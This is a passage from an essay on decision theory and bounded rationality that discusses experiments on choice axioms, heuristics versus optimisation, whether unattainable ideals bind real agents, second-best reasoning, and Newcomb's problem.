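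Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any problem cases. The 110 participants, mostly students, considered six axioms, including transitivity and independence. Each axiom appeared as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Participants could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and they might be paid according to the result. About 85 per cent selected each axiom. To check that people were not just agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer C to A. About 10 per cent selected these.

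Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries that the researchers had picked for their tendency to produce violations. Of those who had selected independence, 75 per cent violated it at least once. Across the six axioms, people violated axioms they had selected in 30 per cent of cases and axioms they had not selected in 24 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the last stage, each participant saw the rule next to the choices that conflicted with it and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything as it was. The researchers later tested only independence and its opposite in a shorter online version with 500 people.

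| Rule violated | Number of violations | Left inconsistent | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
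| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes, since people were over three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. The evidence is good for transitivity, and it fits the view in *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?* that most people try to follow the most basic principles of rationality but are likely to fail in complex situations.

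The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom that Allais attacked. In the laboratory, participants left nearly half of their violations unchanged. Fatigue may explain some of this, because people left more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the session, although in the main experiment that difference could have been due to chance. A stronger reason for doubt is that online participants who had selected the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as those who had selected independence itself. Many of them may simply have followed whichever rule they had picked earlier. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention, but the difference in revision rates between the two rules was not statistically significant in the laboratory either.

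The two designs also give people different reasons to change their minds. Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument about particular gambles, and those who already obeyed the axiom read the case against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed a rule in the abstract and then learned that they had broken it, but they read no argument that breaking it might be sensible. Someone can endorse independence when it is illustrated with coloured circles without realising that it forbids the Allais choices. When she finds out, she might reasonably decide that she endorsed it too quickly.

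### From what people accept to what they should accept

Even if a perfect experiment showed that everyone accepts the independence axiom after reflection, it would not follow that anyone ought to obey it. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that careful reflection tends to lead people to the truth about rationality, or that people ought to follow the principles they endorse.

If reflection leads to the truth, better reasoners should be more likely to accept the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study offers a rough check, because participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question from tests of this kind, which Thorstad quotes, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among participants who had violated independence,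 36 per cent of those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17 per cent dropped it. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. People who dropped the axiom also took longer to respond than people who changed their choices (41 seconds compared with 28), which could mean that they thought harder or that they were confused. These are only correlations, but they don't support the idea that good reasoners converge on independence.

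In the bat and ball question, we can check by arithmetic that the ball costs 5 cents, even if everyone still says 10 cents after hearing the explanation. We have no similar check on whether the 89 tickets should matter in Allais's case. The best substitutes are arguments that people who violate an axiom will lose money, such as the money pump against intransitive preferences, but these depend on further premises. People's considered judgements about cases are therefore some of the only evidence we have, which may be why Savage took his own reaction so seriously.

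The other premise, that people should live up to their own principles, does not depend on reflection revealing any truth. The premise is enough to show that someone who endorses transitivity and breaks it has gone wrong by her own standards. But it gives the axioms no authority over a person who understands Savage's argument and still prefers Gamble 4. A person also passes Gilboa's test of rationality if she keeps her choices because she did not understand the explanation. Savage wanted more than this, since he thought his way of looking at the gambles had a claim to "universality, or objectivity". As Dietrich and colleagues note, he could consistently keep defending his principles to people who rejected them after careful thought.

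Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, argues that Savage and Allais never found common ground because they disagreed about what an axiom is. Savage saw axioms as general characterisations, so a few awkward cases were a reason to think again, while Allais saw each axiom as an empirical claim that those cases would directly refute.

The experiments matter more for prescriptive advice and for design. An adviser who knows that a client wants transitive preferences can point out where they aren't transitive. The firm that writes insurance software can do the same, but it shouldn't assume that a client who makes the Allais choices wants the program to correct them. If she understands the argument against those choices and keeps them anyway, she has good reason to object to a program that maximises expected utility for her.

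### When ignoring information helps

Thorstad gives three reasons why bounded agents may do well to use heuristics. Heuristics save effort, they are sometimes all that an agent can manage, and in some contexts simpler rules reliably perform better than complex ones. He calls the last of these a less-is-more effect, citing work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton. This third reason differs from the resource-rational explanation that heuristics make the best use of a limited mind, because a simpler rule can perform better even when computation is unlimited.

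This is because a complex method has to estimate more quantities from the same data. Suppose the insurance firm wants to estimate the average yearly flood damage to a house in one district, and it has records for that district and a neighbouring one. The true averages, which the firm doesn't know, are $10,000 for the district and $12,000 for its neighbour. Damage in each district varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $6,000, independently of the other. The firm can average the district's own records, or it can ignore the difference between the districts and average all the records.

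When an agent predicts a quantity from a random sample of data, its expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the estimates the method would give over many samples. Variance measures how much those estimates change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable variation in the quantity itself, and no method can remove it. The parts add up because the sampling error and the noise both average to zero, so the terms that multiply them together cancel out.

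With amounts in thousands of dollars, the noise is 36 for both methods, so they differ only in bias and variance. With n years of records from each district, the district's own average has no bias and a variance of 36/n. The pooled average has a bias of 1, because it comes out at 11 instead of 10. But it uses twice as many records, so its variance is 18/n.

| Years of records | Own average | Pooled average | Best blend of the two districts |
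|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

With four years of records, pooling reduces the error from 9 to 5.5, even though it relies on a false assumption. A faster computer would not improve the district's own average, because the firm lacks data. With 18 years of records the two methods are equally good, and with more than that the district's own average is better.

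### Take-the-best

Some heuristics for comparing options work on a similar principle. Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two options scores higher on some quantity. An agent using it checks the available clues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that favours either option, and chooses that option.

For example, the firm may want to know which of two houses will suffer more flood damage. It has three yes-or-no clues: whether the house is below river level, whether it has flooded before, and whether it has a cellar. Take-the-best compares the houses on river level first, and considers past floods only if both are above the river or both are below it. The usual statistical alternative, linear regression, estimates a weight for every clue from past cases, then adds up the weights for each house.

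If the true weights are 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the correct sum, because each clue outweighs all the later ones combined. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, it makes a mistake only when one house is below the river but has neither of the other features, and the other house is above the river but has both. Three clues give eight kinds of house, which can be paired in 28 ways, and take-the-best gets 27 of them right.

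Regression would get all 28 pairs right with the true weights, but the firm has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose a few expensive houses without cellars happened to flood, and the estimated weights are 4, 3 and −1. Regression then puts five pairs in the wrong order and gives both houses in a sixth pair the same score. Take-the-best can go wrong too, because the firm has to learn the order of the clues and which way each one points. But it has fewer quantities to estimate, and small errors in them often make no difference.

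The performance of a rule that stops at the first clue depends on the clues' weights. If many clues are nearly equally important, the rule discards most of what the firm knows. Thorstad describes a similar weakness in a traveller who refuses any hotel without breakfast, even when the money saved would buy the best breakfast in town.

### Dividing money equally

Investment is a harder test for simple rules, because it has a well-developed theory of the best choice. An investor who cares about average return and variance can calculate the ideal portfolio from the averages, variances and covariances of the returns. For 50 shares, the investor must estimate 50 averages, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. A much simpler rule is to put the same amount in each share, which requires no data.

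Two shares are enough to show the problem. Suppose their returns vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a month, and that one truly earns 0.2 points a month more than the other. An optimising investor estimates the difference from past returns and shifts money towards the share that has done better. Suppose she even knows the variances exactly, can bet against a share, and scores a portfolio by its average return minus some multiple of its variance. Optimising then does better than equal division, on average, only if

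n > 2σ²/δ²

where n is the number of months of data, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference in returns. The estimate of the difference has a variance of 2σ²/n, and shifting money pays only if the square of the true difference is larger than that. Here she needs more than 2 × 25/0.04 = 1,250 months, or about 104 years. With only ten years of data, her average loss compared with equal division is more than nine times what she could have gained by knowing the difference exactly.

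### What an ideal agent would do with the same data

In both the flood and the investment examples, the simple rule beats a method that treats its estimates as true. Expected utility theory does not recommend that method, because an ideal agent has probabilities for how large the true difference might be and takes that uncertainty into account.

Suppose the firm doesn't know how much the two districts differ, but knows from experience that neighbouring districts typically differ by about $2,000 in either direction. With 18 years of records, it should give a weight of 3/4 to the district's own average and 1/4 to the neighbour's. As the last column of the flood table shows, this reduces the error to 1.5, compared with 2 for either of the original methods. A Bayesian agent would pool the records if it were certain that the districts were the same. It would approach using only the district's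 own records as it came to think that the difference could be of any size. The heuristic is therefore an extreme case of Bayesian inference, and an agent with moderate expectations does better than one at either extreme.

The investor can improve in the same way. If she expects a difference of about 0.2 points in either direction, then with 1,250 months of data she should act on half of the difference she observes. On average this earns her half of what she would gain from knowing the true difference, while equal division and full optimisation both earn her nothing extra. With ten years of data she should act on only about 9 per cent of the observed difference. Her portfolio is then almost the same as equal division, so the simple rule is close to ideal.

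An ideal agent with the same data as a heuristic cannot do worse than the heuristic on average, if the average is taken over the agent's own probabilities. If the heuristic had a higher expected utility, the agent would see this and choose as the heuristic does. The comparisons also measure success by squared error or by the investor's own score, which are the quantities the ideal agent is trying to optimise. A less-is-more effect is therefore evidence about which procedure to use, and judging the simple procedure to be better requires something like the expected utility criterion.

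But the guarantee depends on the agent's own probabilities, and the theory requires only that these be coherent, not that they be accurate. Suppose the firm initially expects neighbouring districts to differ by about $10,000. With four years of records, it will give the neighbour's figures too little weight, and its error will be 7.8, compared with 5.5 for simple pooling, which ignores the difference between districts. The firm does worse even though its probabilities are coherent and its calculation contains no mistakes. It could avoid this by starting with more accurate expectations, but four years of records from two districts are far too few to work those out.

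## Whether an unattainable standard still applies

An ideal agent would have handled the flood records at least as well as any simple rule, by its own lights, but no household or firm is an ideal agent. Some critics conclude that the ideal places no requirements on real choosers. Their argument has two premises:

1. A norm can require an agent to do something only if the agent can do it ("ought implies can").
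2. No bounded agent can do what ideal decision theory requires.
3. Therefore ideal decision theory requires nothing of bounded agents.

The conclusion follows if "can" has the same meaning in both premises, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

### What bounded agents cannot do

Lipman's agent can have either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime. If the number is not prime, an ideal agent would take the bet. A bounded agent can also take it, by accepting the ticket, but she can't work out in time that it is the better option. More generally, when one of an agent's options is best, that option is within her power even if she can't identify it. So if "can" means that an act is within the agent's power, the second premise is false of single choices.

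The ideal is unattainable for beliefs and general policies. Nobody can hold coherent degrees of belief about every sentence of arithmetic. No one could follow the ideal through an endless series of bets on whether formulas are provable either, because no program can decide provability in every case. For a finite series, some program prints all the right answers, but an agent would need luck to pick it.

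A critic can rescue the second premise by taking "can" to mean "can reliably find and do", but this makes the first premise harder to defend. The usual support for the first premise comes from cases where an act is outside our power altogether. For example, Thorstad (2023) says in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand. Such cases do not show that we are excused from acts that we could easily perform but can't identify. We might say that a driver ought to have taken the other road because the bridge was down, even if she had no way of knowing that it was.

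The critic can fairly reply that this "ought" ignores the driver's information, whereas rationality depends on what she knew. But expected utility already allows for limited information and not for limited calculation, so the dispute is about whether the two limits deserve the same treatment. One argument for equal treatment is that an agent who doesn't know a number's factors is as ignorant as one who doesn't know the height of the river, and both would have to spend time finding out. An argument against it is that the agent with the number in front of her already has all the evidence she needs to settle the question, so if she is confidently wrong, the fault lies in her reasoning.

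Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, considers the same contrast as an objection to ideal theory. If rationality requires certainty about every logical truth, why does it not require certainty about every truth? One of her replies is that a norm to believe all truths defeats itself. Suppose it is raining and you are unsure whether it is. The norm would require you to believe both that it is raining and that you are unsure about it. Once you complied, the second belief would be false. This reply rules out the literal norm, but it does not explain why ignorance of the river's height should excuse a mistake when ignorance of a number's factors does not.

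Carr also doubts that inability always excuses a belief. People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and they make up elaborate stories when shown proof that it doesn't. In one sense they can't believe what the evidence supports, but their belief is still a standard example of irrationality. Carr's explanation is that "can" is very flexible. She can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend in the sense that her skeleton permits it and a few years of stretching would be enough, but in another sense she can't, because she would fall if she tried now.

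Carr applies a standard linguistic account of "ought" to these cases. On this account, whether an "ought" statement is true depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which facts the speaker treats as fixed. An agent ought to do something if she does it in all the highest-ranked possibilities that those facts allow. Suppose Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. Given that she will be late, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both "ought" statements can be true because the speaker treats her lateness as fixed only in the second.

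According to Carr, ideal and non-ideal norms of belief differ in the same way. A person ought never to lose evidence, but if she has forgotten some, she ought to have beliefs that fit what she remembers. Only the second norm treats the limits of memory as fixed, so the "can" implied by the first may be little more than bare possibility. This explains how both norms can be true of one person. It does not show that the ideal "ought" has any authority over her, since we can also say intelligibly what she ought to do if we ignore her lack of wings.

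### The demand for guidance

A critic can also drop the claim about ability and demand that norms be usable. An agent can use a norm if, when she wants to follow it, she could work out from her own beliefs which option satisfies it and choose that option for that reason. In the prime-number bet, the norm "choose the option with the higher expected utility" meets the "ought implies can" requirement because the agent is able to take the better option. But the norm isn't usable, because she can't use it to find that option before the offer expires.

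If every norm had to be usable on every occasion, there would be hardly any norms. Someone who has lost the records of her debts can't use "Repay what you owe." Even the household's simple rule, to buy the first policy under $4,500 that covers the whole house, is unusable if the household can't tell from the small print what a policy covers. It would also be strange if a norm began to apply to an agent just because she bought a faster calculator.

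A more plausible demand is that a theory provide some usable rules, even if its criterion is not one of them. Bales could accept this, since he thought an account of right action might need a separate decision procedure. The criterion then gives us a reason to prefer one usable rule to another. But finding the best usable rule can be as hard as finding the best act, as the designers of bounded-optimal programs discovered. At some point an agent has to adopt a rule without deriving it from the criterion, so this will not satisfy a critic who wants the theory to guide every choice, including the choice of rules.

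### What an unusable ideal is for

Carr's library also illustrates how a norm can apply to people who fail to meet it. The rules might require borrowers to return books on time, to pay a fine if their books are overdue, and to answer calls from the collections agency if the fine is unpaid. A borrower who has broken the first rule is still subject to the others. The ideal is the top of a ranking that also includes people who fall short of it.

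It is less clear why anyone needs to know what the ideal is. Carr reports the economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories of justice, that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, raises a related difficulty for expected utility. Defenders of the theory usually want to say that people ought to behave as the axioms describe, but this doesn't follow even if the axioms define what it is to be rational. They also need an argument that people ought to be rational in that sense.

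One argument for applying an unattainable standard is that the ideal describes what agents have committed themselves to. Someone who promises to pay a team's travel expenses is committed to the total before she has added it up. Similarly, a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems that she will never have time to prove. She can only partly fulfil that commitment, but it still requires her to revise one of her beliefs if somebody shows her that two of them conflict. The argument has less force against someone who understands an axiom such as independence and rejects it, because she can deny having made the commitment. It also provides no way to decide which of infinitely many consequences are worth working out.

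Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, uses the ideal to measure degrees of irrationality. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, most people would understandably give an unproved mathematical theorem a probability of 0.5, and Staffel wants a theory that can explain how rational such a person is. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates Staffel's approach with Anna and Bob, who both know that an event has a probability of 0.5. Anna's degree of belief is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1. Neither matches the known probability, so a theory that only classified people as rational or irrational would treat them alike, even though the squared distance from that probability is 0.0001 for Anna and 0.16 for Bob.

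The ideal might instead be a model, like a physicist's frictionless plane. Tversky and Kahneman, whom Małecka quotes, described the modern theory of risky choice as a normative model of an idealised decision maker. A physicist can ignore friction when it makes little difference to the result, and a household can ignore the effort of calculation when it has a two-column table and thousands of dollars at stake. With 2¹⁰⁰ states, that effort is most of the problem. This reading explains when to trust the theory, but it concedes much of the critic's case, because the theory may then be a poor guide wherever calculation is hard. Carr agrees that the ideal, like a model in physics, leaves out complicating factors, but she insists that its norms are genuine norms and not approximations to them.

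### Putting the limits into the norm

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wanted a theory that took agents' limits into account from the start. Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, describes this as a turn from substantive rationality, which concerns what to prefer, intend or believe, to procedural rationality, which concerns how to inquire. The time and effort that thinking takes matter most for procedural rationality. Thorstad (2023) compares thinking with travel. Walking from Oxford to London when there is a train may be irrational, even for someone who could complete the walk, because it takes time and energy, and a long calculation can be irrational for the same reason.

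The paper also discusses an argument by Abelard Podgorski about how long people may take to form beliefs on new evidence. Many theories require them to respond immediately. One could add a grace period, but setting its length requires first knowing how it is rational to deliberate and how long that takes. So questions about the process of deliberation come first, at least when the limit is one of time.

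Carr objects that nobody has a principled way to decide which limits belong in such a norm. Theorists usually make allowances for slow processing and limited memory, but not for delusions or overconfidence about one's driving. Being universal doesn't distinguish the first kind, because some limits of the second kind are just as widespread. Nor are limits of the second kind the only ones people can reduce, since practice can improve memory. Carr concludes that the line is partly a matter of convention, or varies with context.

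Carr thinks convention also affects which ways of reasoning people accept. In an example from Sinan Dogramaci, a fictional Lagrange infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, and an ideal reasoner could make it, but most people would call his belief a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people rely on one another's testimony and need a small set of shared rules that they can check. Many different sets would do, and a community that settles on one will condemn some perfectly reliable inferences. Norms for limited reasoners can therefore be stricter than ideal norms as well as more lenient. Carr thinks ideal norms are indispensable mainly because they avoid this arbitrary selection. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that understanding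 the fundamental nature of these norms also requires frameworks from non-ideal theory.

Thorstad replies that a theory of bounded rationality need not adopt Dogramaci's view of what evaluation is for. It could require agents to reason in whatever way best promotes accurate belief, given their limits. He separates the limits that count from those that don't by appealing to cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but forgetting a partner's birthday and overrating one's driving are not, because the same architecture allows better conclusions.

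The proposal sorts Carr's examples well but, like bounded optimality, it requires deciding what counts as the machine. This is difficult because an observer can mistake a habit that practice would remove for part of the architecture. Thorstad accepts that researchers will disagree about where to draw the line, and regards this as ordinary scientific disagreement.

Thorstad distinguishes two ways to understand the two camps. On the weak reading, they offer different but compatible kinds of assessment, while on the strong reading they make conflicting claims about the same thing, rationality. He is sympathetic to the strong reading. Nobody posits a second kind of rational action that ignores the limits of human strength, so he sees no need for a kind of rational thought that ignores the limits of human minds.

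The prime-number bet suggests a reason to resist the comparison. The agent could have taken the better side of the bet, but lifting the boulder was never an option. When she later learns that the number was not prime, she can say both that she should have taken the bet and that she was right not to spend a week factoring the number. These judgements are compatible because the first is about the act and the second is about the deliberation. The camps do contradict each other, however, if both claim to give the only correct sense of "rational" for the same act.

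### A badly chosen hotel room

Thorstad uses a search for a conference hotel to show how good deliberation can lead to a bad choice. A traveller plans to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and later books a barely acceptable room near the top of her price range.

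Suppose that comparing all the rooms properly would take an extra hour, which is worth $40 to her, and would on average find her a room worth $25 more. Stopping at the first acceptable room is then the better method by $15. On this occasion, the right method led her to the wrong booking, because the room she rejected was worth $60 more to her than the one she booked, even allowing for the extra mile.

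The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is not worth the resources it uses, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to avoid this paradox and explain why it is tempting. He compares three responses and rejects two of them.

The first, which he calls indirection, is to judge the act by the deliberation behind it. Simon took this view when he wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". The traveller's method was appropriate, so her booking was rational and the paradox disappears. Thorstad objects that indirection gives the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. Suppose someone bets that the ball in the bat-and-ball question costs 10 cents. Checking every hunch would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some bad hunches through. If this was one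 of them, indirection has to count the reasoning and the bet as rational because the checking policy was. A defender could say that an act's rationality depends on the deliberation behind it, but that the deliberation's rationality doesn't depend on the policy behind it, so bad reasoning still makes for a bad bet. She would then need to explain why the two cases differ.

The second response, weakening, is to lower the standard so that a good enough act counts as rational. The philosopher Michael Slote defended such a view in ethics. It lets someone choose a bottle of vinegar without having to spend half an hour in the shop or risk acting wrongly. But Slote also describes a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have had more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since she could at least have given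 it away. He adds that people often withdraw an answer when they see it was mistaken, whereas this view implies that they should stick to it if it was good enough.

Weakening the standard also fails to cover cases where the result is terrible. Thorstad imagines a mother who takes out too large a loan because food, school and the electricity bill occupy all her attention, and whose family is later evicted. The loan was not a satisfactory choice, even if she had divided her attention sensibly. Thorstad also argues that she must have acted irrationally because her family can blame her. This is less convincing, because people often blame one another for choices that were unkind but rational.

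Thorstad defends a response called level separation, which applies a maximising standard separately to acts, to ways of deliberating and to ways of choosing how to deliberate. Booking a room is rational if no other available room has a higher expected utility, and searching by a rule of thumb is rational if no other available way of searching does, counting the effort. The traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally. Nothing was both rational and irrational, so Knight's paradox does not arise. People are tempted to speak of rational irrationality because they want to stress that she deliberated well, but they go too far when they extend the praise to her booking.

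Whether people stress the rationality of an act or of the deliberation behind it can affect how they treat one another. Suppose someone thinks that society owes housing to people who lose their homes, unless they lost them through their own irrational choices. The mother has no claim if the relevant choice is the loan, but she does if it is how she allocated her attention. Thorstad therefore holds that the rationality of deliberation usually deserves at least as much emphasis as the rationality of the act.

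Separating the two standards also clarifies the argument from inability. The traveller could have booked the best room, so the standard for acts did not require the impossible. The standard for deliberation accounts for her limits by comparing only methods she could use. But the separation does not make the standard for acts usable, because the verdict on her booking can't help her unless she notices that the room she rejected was better, in which case she should switch.

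The maximising standard may also be too demanding for another of Thorstad's aims, which is to show that many apparent biases result from rational inquiry. Z Quanbeck, in a response published with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to *Inquiry Under Bounds*, argues that such a demanding view undermines this project. The worry has some force, because a rule of thumb can be quick and fairly accurate without being the best one available, and the maximising standard would count using it as irrational.

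### When getting closer makes things worse

When agents can't reach the ideal, advising them to get as close as they can may not help, because removing one mistake can make an agent's choices worse. Suppose a bet costs 40 and has a 0.3 probability of paying a prize worth 100, so taking it loses 10 on average. An agent that thinks the probability is 0.6 but values the prize at only 50 estimates the bet's worth as 30 and rightly declines. If it corrected only its valuation of the prize, it would estimate the bet's worth as 60 and wrongly accept.

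| Probability the agent uses | Value it puts on the prize | Its estimate of the bet's worth | Choice | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | Decline | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | Accept | −10 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Decline | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Decline | 0 |

Correcting only the valuation leads the agent to accept a losing bet. Correcting only the probability does no harm here, but it would if the bet cost 20: the original agent would accept and gain 10 on average, while an agent with the right probability and the wrong valuation would decline. The two errors offset each other, so correcting only one can make the agent's decisions worse.

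Economists have studied a more general version of the problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. Daoust explains that the theory concerns the relationships that hold between quantities at an optimum. If one of those relationships cannot hold, it may be best to abandon others as well.

Approximating an ideal can mean several things, and some are plainly bad advice. At Daoust's ideal party there are 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking the cake anyway would match the ideal party in one more respect but waste a lot of cake. Keeping the ideal relationship of one piece per guest works better, since it means baking no cake. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that even preserving relationships can be a mistake when the quantities interact, for instance because one is useful only in combination with another or because they cancel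 each other out. In the bet, the agent multiplies its probability by its valuation, so the effect of correcting either depends on the other.

The same thing can happen to a set of beliefs. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair but can't help being 0.9 confident that it will land tails. Her confidence in heads should be 0.5 to match the known chance, but 0.1 for her two confidences to add up to 1. If we square her departure from each rule and add the squares, the total is smallest when her confidence in heads is 0.3, which breaks both rules. The total is then 0.08, compared with 0.16 if she satisfies either rule exactly. Daoust quotes Staffel's similar conclusion that thinkers who can't comply with one principle of rationality must violate others to be as little irrational as possible.

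Daoust warns against applying the economists' theorem too freely. The theorem requires at least three continuous quantities and restricts the values they can take together. Limits on how many steps of reasoning an agent can perform don't easily fit that form. The examples of the bet and the coin show that partial corrections can do harm, but not how often this happens to bounded agents.

Approximating an ideal does help under some conditions. *Unsettled Thoughts* argues, using measures of distance from the ideal, that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Daoust reports that Staffel expects trouble where ideals have several sources that do not always agree, as with the coin. When coherence is the only ideal, an agent can benefit from each step towards it. Suppose someone is 0.8 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confident that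 it won't. The table gives her error, measured as the sum of the squared distances from the truth, and her loss if she pays $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't.

| Confidence in rain | Confidence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 40 cents |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 20 cents |
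| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | none |

The third row is the nearest coherent set of beliefs to the first, and the second row is halfway between them. Each step reduces her error whatever the weather, as well as the loss a bookmaker could impose on her. With squared error, moving straight towards the nearest coherent set always has these effects. But an agent who reached coherence by cutting only her confidence in rain, as in the last row, would be much further from the truth if it rained.

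The improvement is possible because she adjusts the beliefs together and measures progress by the errors that coherence is supposed to reduce. She could still do worse on a particular bet. At 70 cents, she would have bought the ticket on rain before the correction but would refuse it afterwards, so she would miss the winnings if it rained. Daoust adds that agents can safely improve several quantities separately if those quantities contribute to the result independently. This is true of mistakes about two unrelated bets, but not of the probability and the valuation in a single bet.

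Part of the difficulty comes from thinking of an ideal as a perfect state to be copied. Thorstad distinguishes such states from standards that directly judge any belief or process, including imperfect ones. Expected utility can serve as such a standard. With the true figures, it assigns 0 to declining the bet and −10 to accepting it, so it counts against correcting only the agent's valuation. The example is therefore an objection to imitating the ideal agent one feature at a time, not to the standard. But the agent can't apply the standard with figures it doesn't have. As long as it believes the probability is 0.6, the corrected valuation will look like an improvement worth 20.

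## When a theory recommends building agents that disobey it

The gaps between theory and method described so far came from limits on time, data or computing power. A gap can also exist without these limits, because other people and machines respond to what they expect an agent to do. Blackmailers look for victims who will pay, and lenders look for borrowers who will repay even when nobody can make them. A designer who wants an agent to do well in these situations may have to build one that makes choices that are irrational by her own theory.

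### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time in similar cases has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

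The expected utility formula needs a probability that the opaque box is full, and the two older decision theories supply different ones. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given that the agent chooses the option:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Suppose utility is proportional to money and the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist takes one box, because learning that she had done so would be much better news.

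Causal decision theory also lets probabilities depend on the option, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the dependence has to be causal and not merely evidential. The agent's choice has no effect on the box, so the probability that it is full is q whatever she does. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the causal theorist takes both, whatever the value of q.

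One-boxers still win more on average with a much less accurate predictor, as long as its probability of being right is above 0.5005. MacAskill notes that a predictor could reach that accuracy using crude evidence, such as a tendency for Scots to take one box and the English to take two.

### Building the agent before or after the prediction

Suppose a causal decision theorist builds a machine to choose for her in Newcomb's problem and keeps whatever it wins. Her design affects what goes into the boxes if the predictor will study the machine before filling them, but not if the predictor filled them last week after studying her earlier work.

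| When she builds the machine | Expected winnings if it takes one box | Expected winnings if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After the prediction | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

She applies causal decision theory correctly in both cases, building a one-boxing machine in the first and a two-boxing machine in the second. When the first machine faces the boxes, it will leave $1,000 behind for no causal benefit. That choice is irrational by her own criterion, but she was still right to build a machine that would make it.

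An agent that can rewrite its own program is in the same position as the designer. The program it would write for itself is called "Son-of-CDT". A reader's comment on *Can you control the past?* describes two causal theorists, Alice and Bob, who realise that they would do better as one-boxers and decide to change at once. Their new rule would make them take one box if the predictor studied them after the change, but both if it studied them the day before, because the change came too late to influence that forecast.

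Critics find this rule ugly because it gives opposite answers to two problems that differ only in a date. The rule is awkward to state, but it follows from causal decision theory, because a decision can influence only what happens after it.

### Functional decision theory

Adopting evidential decision theory would avoid the awkwardness, but that theory can recommend against smoking even when smoking is harmless. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent chance of the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Nine in ten smokers have the lesion, as do one in ten non-smokers, so the chance of avoiding cancer is 10.8 per cent for smokers and 89.2 per cent for non-smokers. If smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, an evidential theorist values smoking at $109,000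 and refraining at $892,000. She therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the lesion, although smoking doesn't affect whether she has it.

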